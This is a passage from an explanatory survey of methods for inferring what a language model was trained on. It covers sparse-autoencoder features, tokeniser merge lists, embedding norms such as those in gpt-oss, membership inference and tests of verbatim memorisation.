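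Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on each version and had a language model label 100 features from every dictionary. They measured how well the labels predicted where the features were active. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. In the smallest, the random versions scored noticeably lower. This fits an earlier finding by Bricken and colleagues that such scores could be used to distinguish a trained one-layer model from a random one.

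A further control suggests that the random versions did so well because they turned each token into the same vector every time it occurred. When each token instead received a new random vector at every occurrence, the scores fell almost to chance. Later layers add to a token's vector instead of replacing it, so the activations at " Wikipedia" remain distinctive, and an autoencoder can learn a feature for them. The label "references to Wikipedia" would then predict the feature's activations very well, even though the network had never learned from any text. GPT-2's layer 0 feature requires little more than a consistent vector for each token, since it depends only on the token and its position.

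Heap and colleagues also use a simple calculation to show how structure can survive a random layer. Suppose that the input is x = Dz + ε, where z is a list of strengths that are mostly near zero, D holds the corresponding directions and ε is noise. Multiplying by any matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z + Wε

The list z stays the same, and only the directions change, from D to WD. Real layers do more than multiply by a matrix, but in small experiments with random nonlinear networks, sparse structure survived and sometimes seemed to increase.

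Trained and random models differed in one way that the interpretability scores did not capture. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. The spread grew with depth in trained models, as features became less tied to particular words, but stayed low in random models.

The random-model test therefore casts most doubt on single-word features. There is no reason to expect a random network to make "/wiki" more likely after "Wikipedia", as Llama's feature does, or to keep a feature active on ordinary words throughout an encyclopaedia article. Fixed strings such as "wikipedia.org" are harder to judge, because even random attention mixes in information from earlier tokens. A feature that covers both "Wikipedia" and "Wikimedia" is also ambiguous, because the grouping need not come from any later layer. One of the random versions kept the trained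 token vectors, in which related words may already be similar.

Heap and colleagues argue that a high average score can't show that dictionaries for trained models contain anything beyond such simple features, though they don't claim that the dictionaries contain only those.

### Handling single tokens separately

Dooms and Wilhelm (2025) estimate in *Tokenized SAEs* that 35 to 45 percent of the features in Bloom's GPT-2 dictionaries reconstruct common single tokens, and that almost 70 percent reconstruct common pairs. They argue that this happens because the last few tokens largely determine the activations, even in deep layers, and because some short sequences are over a million times more common than others in the autoencoder's training text. An autoencoder can therefore reduce its total error most by devoting features to common words and phrases.

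Their solution is to add a table with one vector for every token in the vocabulary:

x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ + T(t)

T(t) is the table's vector for the current token, *t*. It starts as the model's activation for that token with no preceding text, and training then adjusts it. The table supplies the part of the activation that comes from the token itself, so the features can represent what the context adds.

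On GPT-2 small, tokenised autoencoders matched the reconstruction quality of ordinary ones with about 25 percent fewer active features. Fewer than 5 percent of their features activated on any single token presented alone. Dooms and Wilhelm also rated the complexity of some features from 1 (a single token) to 5 (deep meaning), without knowing which dictionary each came from. The average rating rose from 1.7 to 3.0 for one type of autoencoder and from 1.1 to 2.9 for another, though the sample was small.

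A tokenised dictionary would be a good test of GPT-2's Wikipedia features. A feature for the bare word should mostly disappear, because the dictionary's lookup table already covers that word, while a feature that depends on context should remain. But the table covers only single tokens, so a feature for "wikipedia.org" could also remain, even if it responds only to that string.

Dooms and Wilhelm also found a minority of layer 8 features that did not respond to any of 212,000 common sequences of up to six tokens. These had more interesting meanings than the rest, so they are a sensible place to look for a feature for encyclopaedic prose.

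### A new seed gives a different dictionary

An autoencoder starts training from random weights, which depend on a number called the *seed*. Paulo and Belrose trained autoencoders that differed only in their seeds, then matched the features between each pair of dictionaries. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder direction and matching by decoder direction gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (an angle of about 45 degrees or less) in both cases.

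For Pythia 160M, with about 32,000 features per dictionary, 42 percent of the features were shared between dictionaries. For one part of Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features, 30 percent were shared. Even among nine Pythia dictionaries, about 35 percent of the features in each dictionary appeared in none of the others.

Some of the unshared features were easy to interpret. One dictionary had a feature for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, a pattern that might seem to reveal a legal source. Its label scored 0.865 out of 1. The feature paired with it in the second dictionary had a similarity to it of only 0.10 and responded to stray characters inside longer words. A researcher with only the second dictionary might have concluded that the model had no feature for these citations.

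Overlap was lower in larger dictionaries and rose with longer training. It was also higher for ReLU autoencoders, the type Bloom used for GPT-2, than for the TopK type that Llama Scope is based on. GPT-2's Wikipedia features therefore probably depend less on the seed than Llama's, though confirming this would require retraining both dictionaries.

### Splitting and absorption

The size of a dictionary also affects which features it contains. In *feature splitting*, one broad feature in a small dictionary corresponds to several narrower ones in a larger dictionary, as when a feature for mathematics splits into features for algebra and geometry. A Wikipedia feature could split into separate features for links, citations and mentions of the name in a sentence. The number of Wikipedia features is therefore not a reliable measure of how much Wikipedia text a corpus contains.

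Feature absorption, in which a general feature stays off because a more specific one is active, is harder to notice. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) describes a feature in Gemma 2 2B that seemed to respond to words beginning with "S" but was inactive on " short", where a feature for the word "short" was active instead. Removing the "starts with S" component from the "short" feature eliminated most of its effect on the model's answer about the word's first letter, so the specific feature was supplying the first-letter information in place of the general one.

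Suppose "website name" has direction p and "Wikipedia" has direction w, both of length one and at right angles, and the activation at " Wikipedia" is p + w. Two separate features reconstruct it with a strength of 1 each, for a sparsity penalty of 2λ. A single feature along p + w reconstructs it equally well with a strength of √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. Training therefore favours a Wikipedia feature that includes the "website name" direction, with the separate website feature switched off there.

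Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and changing a dictionary's size or sparsity did not eliminate it. So if a feature for website names is inactive on "Wikipedia", the model may still represent Wikipedia as a website.

### More data and fewer false discoveries

The features a dictionary learns also depend on how much text it is trained on. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. Only 2 percent of features closely matched one in the reference after training on 5 million tokens, rising to 29 percent after 50 million. Reconstruction quality came close to the reference with much less data, so good reconstruction is weak evidence that individual features would stay the same with more training.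 The smaller dataset may not explain all of the remaining 71 percent, since the seed experiments suggest that even two runs on all 500 million tokens would disagree on many features.

The choice of text had an effect at any given size. Choosing varied activations often produced features with better interpretability scores than choosing at random, but random choice generally gave better reconstructions. So the dictionary with the most readable labels may not be the one that best represents the model's usual activations.

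Dictionaries are especially likely to miss rare features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* describes a test of four types of autoencoder on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features, some far more common than others. All four explained about 71 percent of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features, and the best recovered 43 percent. The features they recovered were almost exclusively the most common ones. A dictionary could easily have no feature for a small website, even if the model represents that website.

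Searching a large dictionary creates the opposite risk, because some of its features will match almost any property by chance. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) addresses this with *knockoffs*, which are artificial copies that imitate the correlations among the real features but have no connection of their own to the property under study. A real feature counts as a discovery only if it is sufficiently more useful than its copy. Of the 512 most active features in a Pythia-70M dictionary, 129 passed this test when the task was to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The method is designed to keep false discoveries to 10 percent on average, or about 13 of the 129.

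Enkhbayar goes too far in describing the other 75 percent as noise or spurious correlations, because a good Wikipedia feature should fail a test about film reviews. To study source features, a researcher could run the same procedure on documents labelled by website. The guarantee also relies on treating the features as normally distributed, a doubtful approximation for features that are usually zero.

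### Features that recur and affect the output

Many features survive a change of seed. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 autoencoders on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, and found that the features of one reappeared in the other 95 about 75 percent of the time on average. Many features reappeared nearly every time, a smaller group hardly ever did, and relatively few were in between. The average is higher than in Paulo and Belrose's experiments partly because only the decoder directions had to match.

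The stable features, those that recurred, were also more important to the model. Gerasimov and colleagues removed features from the reconstructed activations and ran the rest of GPT-2 on the result. They removed four unstable features for every stable one because unstable features are active less often. Removing stable features still damaged both the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much more than removing unstable ones.

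Unstable features mostly responded to surface details of the text, such as punctuation or fragments of words. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9 percent of their labels, compared with 11.3 percent for stable features. Some stable features responded to single words, so a feature for "Wikipedia" could well be stable, though one for the letters "wik" seems less likely to be. GPT-2's Wikipedia features activate less often than the average stable or unstable feature. This is some evidence against their being stable, although activation rates from different dictionaries are not strictly comparable.

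The information behind an unstable feature may still be present in the model. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features of different dictionaries occupy much the same region of activation space, but that each autoencoder divides that region differently. A Wikipedia feature could therefore disappear from a dictionary trained with a new seed while the model's representation of Wikipedia stayed the same.

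A feature that recurs and changes the output is therefore more than a product of one dictionary, but its effect on the output needs a separate test. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) proves that a model's activations and outputs on ordinary text do not, in general, determine what an intervention will do. An intervention can move the activations in a direction in which they don't vary on that text, and two models that behave identically on the text may respond differently.

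Guo and colleagues illustrate this with Gemma 2 9B, which gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the feature that an activation-based method ranked first barely changed the probability, while ablating the one it ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. They picked this example after the main analysis, but the overall results agree with it. Across four pairs of models and dictionaries, a simple probe predicted the correct sign for only 17 to 35 percent of the ablations that had any effect, compared with 91 to 97 percent for predictions from the model's gradients, which measure how sensitive its output is to small changes in the activations.

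### How much a feature says about the corpus

Suppose that a Wikipedia feature passes every one of these tests. It would then be reasonable to attribute it to the model, but it might still say little about whether Wikipedia's pages were in the corpus. Bayes' rule shows how much. Say that a model develops such a feature with probability 0.9 if its corpus included the site and 0.6 if it did not, because other pages mention the site so often. (These numbers, and those that follow, are invented.) Starting from even odds, the probability that the site was in the corpus is

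(0.9 × 0.5) ÷ (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5) = 0.45 ÷ 0.75 = 60%

The feature raises the probability by only ten percentage points.

The strength of a missing feature as evidence depends on how many of the model's features the dictionary finds. If it finds all of them, then with the same numbers, failing to find one lowers the probability from 50 to 20 percent, a larger change than finding it would make. If it finds only half, the chances of finding this one fall to 0.45 and 0.30. Finding it still raises the probability to 60 percent, but not finding it lowers the probability only to 44 percent.

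Several Wikipedia features are also not independent pieces of evidence, since mentions of Wikipedia on other websites could have produced all of them. GPT-2 small has at least five features with "Wiki" or "Wikipedia" in their labels. Treating them as independent would multiply the odds by 0.9 ÷ 0.6 = 1.5 for each feature, raising them to 1.5⁵, or about 7.6 to 1. That would give an 88 percent probability that the training data included Wikipedia's pages, which OpenAI had removed.

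The result differs for a pattern that people rarely reproduce elsewhere, such as the internal page codes of an obscure website. If the probability of finding a feature for those codes were 0.3 with the site in the corpus and 0.01 without it, finding one would raise the probability that the site was in the corpus from 50 to 97 percent.

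## What a model's vocabulary and embeddings give away

A model's vocabulary, the list of tokens it can read and write, also contains traces of the text used to build it, and inspecting it doesn't require a sparse autoencoder. Companies often publish vocabularies even for closed models so that customers can estimate the cost of a query. An algorithm builds the vocabulary by counting strings in a collection of text, so an odd entry, such as a username or a gambling slogan, is evidence that the string occurred many times in that collection. The developer may have trained the model on a different collection.

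### How a frequent string becomes a token

*Data Mixture Inference* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2024) explains that nearly all modern language models use *byte-pair encoding*. The algorithm splits its training text into words and the words into bytes, which are the first tokens. It then repeatedly finds the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens and joins that pair into a new token everywhere in the text, until the vocabulary reaches the size the developer chose.

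Suppose that the text consists of "wiki" five times, "kind" four times and "wild" three times, with letters standing in for bytes.

| Merge | Most frequent pairs | New token | "wiki" becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | k + i (9), w + i (8), i + k (5) | ki | w, i, ki |
| 2 | w + i (8), i + ki (5), ki + n (4) | wi | wi, ki |
| 3 | wi + ki (5), ki + n (4), n + d (4) | wiki | wiki |

If "wiki" had occurred only three times, the first two merges would have been the same, but the third would have produced a piece of "kind". Stopping after three merges would have left no token for "wiki". Real tokenisers perform tens or hundreds of thousands of merges, but a string still has to be frequent enough to be merged into a token before the vocabulary is full.

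The algorithm that builds the vocabulary counts occurrences and ignores how many documents they come from, so a single document can add tokens to it. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) traced some strange tokens in StarCoder2, a family of code-writing models, to their sources in its public tokeniser data. Several long tokens came from one document that repeats a very long variable name to show what Java allows. Others came from a single list of Wordle solutions in Swiss German dialects.

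Developers usually train the tokeniser separately from the model, on a smaller dataset. In *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models*, Tong, Du and colleagues (2025) consider this dataset typically representative of the model's training data, whereas *Problematic Tokens* (2024) describes the vocabulary as built independently of that data. Practice varies. According to Hayase and colleagues, Meta built Llama 3's tokeniser by copying the 100,000 merges of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 tokeniser and adding 27,744 of its own. Most of the vocabulary of Llama 3, the model with the Wikipedia feature, therefore reflects text that OpenAI chose.

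### Usernames that models could not repeat

In 2023, Rumbelow and Watkins described tokens that made GPT-2 and GPT-3 behave strangely. The best known is " SolidGoldMagikarp", a username. Models given such a token might fail to repeat it or might produce unrelated text. The usual explanation is that such strings were common in the tokeniser's training text but rare or absent in the model's, so the model had tokens for them but learned little about how to use them.

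Land and Bartolo turned this explanation into an automatic search. Each token has an input vector, or *embedding*, which the model looks up when it reads the token. In models with separate input and output matrices, training changes this vector only when the token occurs in the text, apart from any *weight decay*, a rule that shrinks weights slightly at every step. The vector of an unused token therefore shrinks towards zero or stays at its starting value, which is usually small. Its length, or *norm*, is a simple warning sign:

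‖e‖ = √(e₁² + e₂² + … + e_d²)

For models that use one matrix for both input and output embeddings, Land and Bartolo instead measured how closely a token's vector resembles those of tokens known to be unused. They then prompted the model to repeat each of the most suspicious 2 percent of tokens. They counted a token as under-trained if the model never gave it a probability of at least 1 percent. In OLMo, an open model with public training data, the indicators correlated closely with how often each token had occurred in training.

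Several models share a tokeniser, which makes it possible to see how much the model's own data matters:

| Tokeniser | Model | Trained on the tokeniser's data? | Under-trained tokens confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | GPT-2 XL | Yes | 67 of 999 |
| GPT-2 | Phi-2 | No | 103 of 999 |
| GPT-2 | GPT-J 6B | No | 200 of 999 |
| GPT-NeoX | GPT-NeoX 20B | Yes | 10 of 993 |
| GPT-NeoX | Pythia 6.7B | Yes | 14 of 993 |
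| GPT-NeoX | OLMo v1.7 7B | No | 178 of 993 |

The token " SolidGoldMagikarp" failed the test in GPT-J and Phi-2 but was not among the confirmed cases in GPT-2. All three models have it in their vocabularies, so you can't tell from the vocabulary alone whether a given model learned it.

Some under-trained tokens are intermediate pieces of longer tokens, which byte-pair encoding keeps in the vocabulary, as it keeps "wi" and "ki" in the example. GPT-2 has a token " TheNitrome" because it has one for the username " TheNitromeFan", and the tokeniser uses the shorter one only when the rest of the name is missing. *GlitchPatch* (2026) repairs such tokens in finished models by changing how the tokeniser splits the affected text.

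### What the order of merges shows

Hayase and colleagues used the merge list to estimate the mixture of text behind a tokeniser. At every step, the pair that the algorithm merged must have been at least as frequent as every other pair. If αᵢ is the share of category *i* in the mixture and cᵢ(m) is the frequency of pair *m* in a sample of that category, then the merged pair *m* and any competitor *p* satisfy

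Σᵢ αᵢ cᵢ(m) ≥ Σᵢ αᵢ cᵢ(p)

As an invented example, suppose that a semicolon followed by a new line makes up 20 of every 1,000 pairs in code and none in English, while "t" followed by "h" makes up 5 in code and 30 in English. If a tokeniser merged the semicolon pair first, that pair must have been at least as common as "th" in its training text. The share of code, α, must then satisfy 20α ≥ 5α + 30(1 − α), so at least two-thirds of the text was code. Thousands of merges give many such inequalities, and a computer searches for the mixture that violates them least. GPT-4o's tokeniser merged the semicolon pair at step 52, which suggests that its training text contained a good deal of code.

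In tests on known mixtures of ten languages, the typical error was about 0.015 percentage points. It was about 1.3 points for five kinds of English text, such as books, web pages and Wikipedia, because these share most of their vocabulary. The method also needs samples that resemble the tokeniser's training text. When Hayase and colleagues trained tokenisers on web pages but took their samples from Wikipedia, the error for ten languages rose to about 1.7 points.

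They then estimated that the text used to train GPT-2's tokeniser was 99 percent English, that the text for GPT-3.5's was 63 percent code, and that the text for GPT-4o's was 39 percent non-English. For the first Llama model, their estimate from the merge list was 23.1 percent books and only 11.3 percent web text, whereas Meta reported that the model's training data was 4.5 percent books and 82 percent Common Crawl and C4. Hayase and colleagues suspect that Meta trained the tokeniser on a different mixture. If so, the estimate is a poor guide to the model's own training data.

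### Chinese spam in GPT-4o's vocabulary

OpenAI introduced a new tokeniser with GPT-4o in May 2024. Within days, MIT Technology Review reported that Chinese spam websites had polluted its training data (quoted in Language Log's *OpenAI's Chinese problem*). Experts blamed inadequate cleaning, and OpenAI did not answer the magazine's questions, according to the report's text in the AI Incident Database.

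In *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), six experts labelled all of the tokens in this vocabulary with more than two Chinese characters, about 1,660 in total. They assigned 459 to online gambling and 219 to adult content, together 41 percent. The conference version of the paper gives a lower figure, more than 23 percent, so the count evidently depends on how one classifies ambiguous phrases. The vocabulary of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 contained no such tokens.

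GPT-4o repeated 96 percent of normal Chinese tokens correctly but only 54 percent of the spam tokens. GPT-4 Turbo, whose older vocabulary splits the same phrases into several shorter tokens, repeated all of them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the spam appeared in long runs of slogans in the pretraining data but was absent from later training. The model would then associate the slogans with each other without learning to explain or repeat them.

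mC4, a public multilingual corpus, includes text from a Chinese news website. Most of it is ordinary news, but gambling slogans fill the beginning and the end, and one of them occurs 67 times. A crawler can therefore collect a gambling company's name many times without visiting the company's site.

Zhang and colleagues also estimated how common the spam was. Tokens that enter the vocabulary later tend to be rarer, so a token's number roughly indicates its frequency. For mC4, this method gave an estimate of 3.1 percent for the polluted share of Chinese text, when the true figure was 2.1 percent. Applied to GPT-4o, it suggested that pages related to one adult film performer made up about 0.5 percent of the Chinese training data. When the researchers mixed such pages into The Pile at that rate and trained a new tokeniser, the performer's name became token 181,497, close to its number in GPT-4o's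 vocabulary, 185,946. This makes the estimate plausible for the tokeniser's data, but applying it to the model's data assumes that the two were alike, and Zhang and colleagues call the result speculation.

### The embeddings of gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI released the weights of two models that use an extended version of this tokeniser. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes the training data only as trillions of tokens of text, with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge, and mentions a filter for harmful content. But anyone with the weights can examine the embeddings. An independent analyst examined them in September 2025, and readers discussed the results on the technology forum Hacker News, in a thread that frontpage reproduces.

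The analyst plotted a histogram of the norms of all 201,088 embeddings. About 936 tokens form a separate group with norms around 2. Almost all are reserved special tokens or single bytes, including the byte values F5 to FF, which never occur in valid UTF-8, the standard encoding for text. Land and Bartolo had found the same bytes unused in other models. The analyst concluded that the whole group had probably never occurred in training.

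The English tokens with the highest embedding norms include " accordingly" (246.7), " code" (243.7) and "The" (233.2). Many are common words or words typical of step-by-step reasoning. The analyst suggested that the model may have been trained on coding problems last, while weight decay slightly shrank the embeddings of other tokens. The analyst's other suggestion was that training may make unusually large changes to the embeddings of words used in reasoning.

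The highest norms among tokens with non-English characters, about 194 to 214, were more surprising. Many of these tokens were Chinese phrases from lottery promotions, betting platforms and adult sites, while others were in Abkhaz, Armenian and Thai. The name of a Chinese nationalist and military forum also had one of the highest norms among Chinese tokens. If the model had never been trained on these strings, they would probably be in the low-norm group with the unused bytes.

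To see which ones the models could recognise, the analyst took the 50 Chinese tokens with the highest norms and asked five OpenAI models to translate each and name its language. Each model got every token four times. The published results have 49 entries:

| Model | Right all four times | Two or three times | Once | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 18 | 10 | 2 | 19 |
| GPT-5 mini | 4 | 6 | 7 | 32 |
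| GPT-5 nano | 8 | 10 | 3 | 28 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 12 | 13 | 6 | 18 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 10 | 6 | 7 | 26 |

All five models always recognised the nationalist forum's name and a phrase for a category of adult film. No model ever recognised 11 of the other entries, most of them lottery or betting phrases. The control, Anthropic's Claude 4, was always right, so the phrases are not too hard to translate. Claude presumably splits each phrase into several ordinary tokens, as GPT-4 Turbo does.

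The recognised phrases seemed to turn up more often on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The number of GitHub search hits for a token and the number of correct answers had a Spearman rank correlation of 0.448, where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical rankings. The analyst took this as weak evidence that OpenAI had used text from GitHub, which hosts spam and lists of phrases for content filters to block, but conceded that phrases with many GitHub hits may just be common across the internet.

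### What the critics got right

The analyst claims that OpenAI trained its models on phrases from adult websites. One commenter in the thread on frontpage objected that the analysis shows only that the models encountered phrases also found on adult websites. Another pointed out that advertisements for such sites are everywhere in pirated and repackaged Chinese content, including on GitHub and YouTube. The news site in mC4 supports both objections. The analyst's own suggestion about block lists weakens the claim further, since a developer could acquire an explicit phrase from a file meant to filter such phrases out.

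A third commenter questioned whether weight decay explains the low norms, because developers commonly exempt embeddings from it. OpenAI's model card does not mention weight decay, and Land and Bartolo found that practice differs even among open models. But without weight decay, an unused embedding stays at its starting value, so a tight group of short vectors still suggests unused tokens. This reasoning requires separate input and output matrices, which gpt-oss appears to have. The model card lists 1.16 billion parameters for the two together, which matches the size of two full matrices (2 × 201,088 × 2,880).

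High norms are harder to interpret. They probably mean that training changed these embeddings, but the change could depend on how often a token occurred, its contexts, the stage of training and the training settings. The similar norms of an adult-site phrase (212) and "The" (233) don't mean that the two were about equally common.

The weakest part of the analysis is its conclusion that unrecognised tokens were probably absent from the training data. All of these tokens were selected for their high norms, which suggest that they were present. OpenAI also describes a single pretraining dataset for both gpt-oss models, yet gpt-oss-20b translated two of the tokens correctly every time and gpt-oss-120b never did. A model can evidently fail on a token that occurred in its training data, as Zhang and colleagues also suggest.

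Some of the analyst's own translations were also wrong. The analyst translated a Chinese term as "no code", then corrected it after a reader pointed out that it means "uncensored". Errors like this could affect the results, because scoring translations requires knowing the right answer.

The output matrix can be misread in similar ways. Miyashita (2026), in *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, used singular value decomposition, which finds the main directions in a matrix, and listed the tokens that score highest on each. In Gemma 2 2B, the most tightly clustered list consists of English words spelled with the long s of old printed books. Miyashita concludes that Google's pretraining corpus contains a substantial volume of digitised historical documents. But Land and Bartolo found many tokens with a long s among the *under-trained* ones in the first Gemma models, which have the same vocabulary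 as Gemma 2. Unused tokens tend to have similar output vectors because training pushes them all in the same direction. The cluster could therefore mean that old books were common in the text used to build the tokeniser but rare in the text used to train the model.

### Membership inference

*Membership inference* means determining whether a text or dataset was part of a model's training data. A typical method measures how well the model predicts the words in a passage, on the theory that it does better on text it was trained on. Researchers usually report the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member and equals 0.5 for random guessing.

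These methods are usually unreliable on large language models. Tong and colleagues explain that large models train on huge datasets and repeat them only a few times, so any one passage leaves a faint trace. Testing a method is also difficult, because few researchers can afford to train a large model on a known corpus. They rely on other people's models, and may mislabel which passages were in the training data or compare members and non-members that differ in other ways. If all the members date from before 2023 and all the non-members from after it, a program that looks only for dates can tell them apart without using the model. *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* (Jain, Upman and Gowda, 2026) cites Duan and colleagues, who found that many methods performed close to chance on models trained on The Pile, and Das and colleagues, who showed that differences between the two groups explain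 some reported successes.

Tokenisers take little compute to train, so researchers can train many on known data and properly test methods for detecting that data. Tong and colleagues did this with websites from C4. Their best method, based on distinctive tokens, reached an AUC of 0.771 for a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens. Jain and colleagues raised this to 0.875 on the same benchmark of 4,133 sites by measuring how much of a site's text consists of rare tokens.

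A string becomes a token if it occurs often enough in the corpus. Suppose a string needs 1,000 occurrences and gets 950 from the rest of the corpus. A site that uses it 80 times makes the difference, so finding the token is evidence that the site was included. A word with millions of occurrences becomes a token with or without the site. Once the tokens are known, merge order adds little about individual sites, but it does reveal the overall mixture of languages and code.

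Even the better method would produce many false alarms in a realistic search. With the threshold set to flag 1 percent of non-members, it caught 36.8 percent of members. In the benchmark, where half the sites are members, about 97 percent of flagged sites would be members. If only one candidate site in a hundred were a member, the figure would fall to about 27 percent. The method also assumes that the researcher can train tokenisers in the same way on similar data. A positive result is evidence about the tokeniser's training data, which may differ from the model's.

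The gpt-oss analysis infers what was in GPT-5's training data from the tokens it can translate. A model can't read the characters inside a single token, so it can translate one reliably only if it learned about that token in training. A token that GPT-5 translates correctly four times out of four was therefore almost certainly in its training data at some stage. Such confidence is rare for a commercial model with secret training data, but it applies only to a short string. Membership inference usually concerns a document, an author or a website, and a slogan copied across thousands of pages doesn't identify any of these.

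### Tokens and features as evidence

A token and a feature can both involve the same string, such as "Wikipedia", but they come about in different ways:

| | Token | Feature |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Pair counts in the tokeniser's text | The model's training, then the autoencoder's |
| What it matches | One exact string | A string, a format or something broader |
| Main uncertainty | Whether the model's data was similar | Whether the feature is more than a product of one dictionary |
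| Can mentions on other sites produce it? | Yes | Yes |
| Does it show that the model learned something? | Only if the model also handles the token well | Yes, if training produced it and it affects the output |

Tokens are more definite evidence than features because anyone can look them up, and the result doesn't depend on a random seed or on a label that another model wrote. But one repetitive document can be enough to create a token, and a developer can copy a whole vocabulary from another company. Features are less informative about exact strings, but they show more of what a model learned to do with them.

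Llama 3.1 8B's vocabulary includes the token "/wiki", but this is no evidence about Meta's training data if Meta took the token from OpenAI. The model's Wikipedia feature, however, connects "Wikipedia" with "/wiki", and Llama could have learned that connection only from text that Meta trained it on, whichever sites the text came from.

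## From recognising a source to remembering its text

A model that follows "Wikipedia" with "/wiki" has learned something about how people write the site's name and address, which is different from being able to recite a Wikipedia article.

### Measuring verbatim memorisation

Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025), in *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, use the standard definition of verbatim memorisation. A passage is *k-extractable* if a model that receives k tokens of it produces the exact continuation from the training data. The model must use greedy decoding, which means always choosing the most probable next token. For a continuation of n tokens, the memorisation score is the share that the model gets right:

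M = (1/n) Σᵢ 1(xᵢ = yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the model's token at position *i*, yᵢ is the original token, and 1(…) equals 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. The passage counts as memorised only if M = 1, so a single wrong token in a 32-token continuation, a common length, rules it out by lowering M to 0.97.

Lasy and colleagues applied this test to GPT-Neo 125M, a small open model trained on The Pile. They took about 16 million samples of 100 tokens from The Pile's copy of Wikipedia and used the first half of each as the prompt. The model completed 4,047 of them perfectly, or about one in 4,000. One of these completions comes from a short article on Franz Beckert, who competed in the 1936 Summer Olympics. The memorised continuation is a "References" heading followed by the category "1907 births". Given a shorter prompt, the model wrote instead that Beckert was born in Berlin.

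The quoted parts of that passage never mention Wikipedia, so a feature for the word would probably stay inactive while the model reproduced it. Such a feature is therefore not necessary for memorisation. It isn't sufficient either, since GPT-2 has several Wikipedia features even though OpenAI removed Wikipedia's pages from its training data.

A model can continue a passage exactly without having stored it, so an exact continuation is strong evidence of training only when the passage is hard to guess. Suppose a model that had never seen the text would still choose each token correctly with probability p, independently of the others. It would get all 32 tokens right with probability p³². That is 52 percent for a formulaic text with p = 0.98, and about one in four billion with p = 0.5.

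The test can also give different results on different computers. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, could not reproduce 10 to 20 percent of the sequences that earlier researchers had recorded as extractable from the same models. They suspect that small numerical differences in hardware and software were the cause.

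### "According to Wikipedia"

In *According to*, Weller, Marone and colleagues (2023) tested whether naming a source makes a model quote it. They added an instruction such as "Answer according to Wikipedia" to a question, then calculated the response's QUIP-Score, which is the share of its 25-character sequences (about five words each) that also occur in The Pile's copy of Wikipedia. Wikipedia articles score 99.9 percent and random documents from The Pile score 17.0 percent, so even unrelated text shares many short phrases with Wikipedia.

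The table gives ChatGPT's scores on two sets of factual questions (Natural Questions and HotpotQA) and one set of requests for simple explanations (ELI5).

| Instruction added to the question | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | ELI5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.8 | 28.3 | 24.1 |
| Use only what can be attributed to Wikipedia | 37.0 | 30.4 | 28.0 |
| Use nothing from Wikipedia | 32.0 | 26.8 | 24.7 |
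| Use information from GitHub | 28.2 | 23.2 | 24.3 |
| Use information from Reddit | 26.5 | 22.4 | 21.9 |

Naming Wikipedia raised the score on Natural Questions by 4.2 points, a relative gain of 13 percent. Relative gains for the other models ranged from 5 percent (Koala 7B on HotpotQA) to 105 percent (FLAN-T5 XXL on ELI5).

Forbidding the use of Wikipedia had little effect, and on ELI5 the overlap even rose slightly. Asking for Reddit lowered the overlap by 2.2 to 6.3 points. Weller and colleagues conclude that models can quote more or quote less on request, but naming a source may only change the kind of text the model writes, as web addresses did in the metadata experiments. This could also explain why forbidding Wikipedia had little effect, since the instruction still contains the name and suggests no other style.

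Encyclopaedic prose has many stock phrases, and a model could use more of them without recalling any particular article. A good control would score the same responses against Wikipedia articles written after the model's training. If the instruction raised overlap with those articles by as much, style would explain the gain.

Higher scores go with fewer errors. Weller and colleagues read 50 responses from each of four score ranges and found false statements in 22 percent of those scoring between 25 and 50 percent and in 6 percent of those scoring above 75 percent. With the instruction, ChatGPT's average score stayed between 25 and 50 percent, and correct answers on Natural Questions rose only from 32.9 to 33.9 percent.

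The effect also depends on a model's ability to follow instructions. A version of T5 without instruction tuning scored about the same with and without the reference to Wikipedia, while its instruction-tuned relative, FLAN-T5, scored roughly twice as high with it. The effect also occurs with the US tax code. When Weller and colleagues asked ChatGPT to answer tax questions according to the code, the answers' overlap with it rose from 4.4 to 13.3 percent.

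The most capable model in these experiments was GPT-4, which was tested only on ELI5. Nobody seems to have directly repeated the experiment on newer models. *Verifiable by Design* (2024) uses the same score, but it trains models to quote more, so it doesn't show the effect of a source's name alone.

A model may also be able to identify the relevant article without being able to use its contents. *Cite Pretrain* (2025) tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to answer TriviaQA questions and cite a Wikipedia article for each answer. The model answered 34.7 percent of the questions correctly, but 59.6 percent of its citations were correct. Titles are often easy to guess, because the right citation for a question about a person is usually the article with that person's name.

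### Planting passages in the training data

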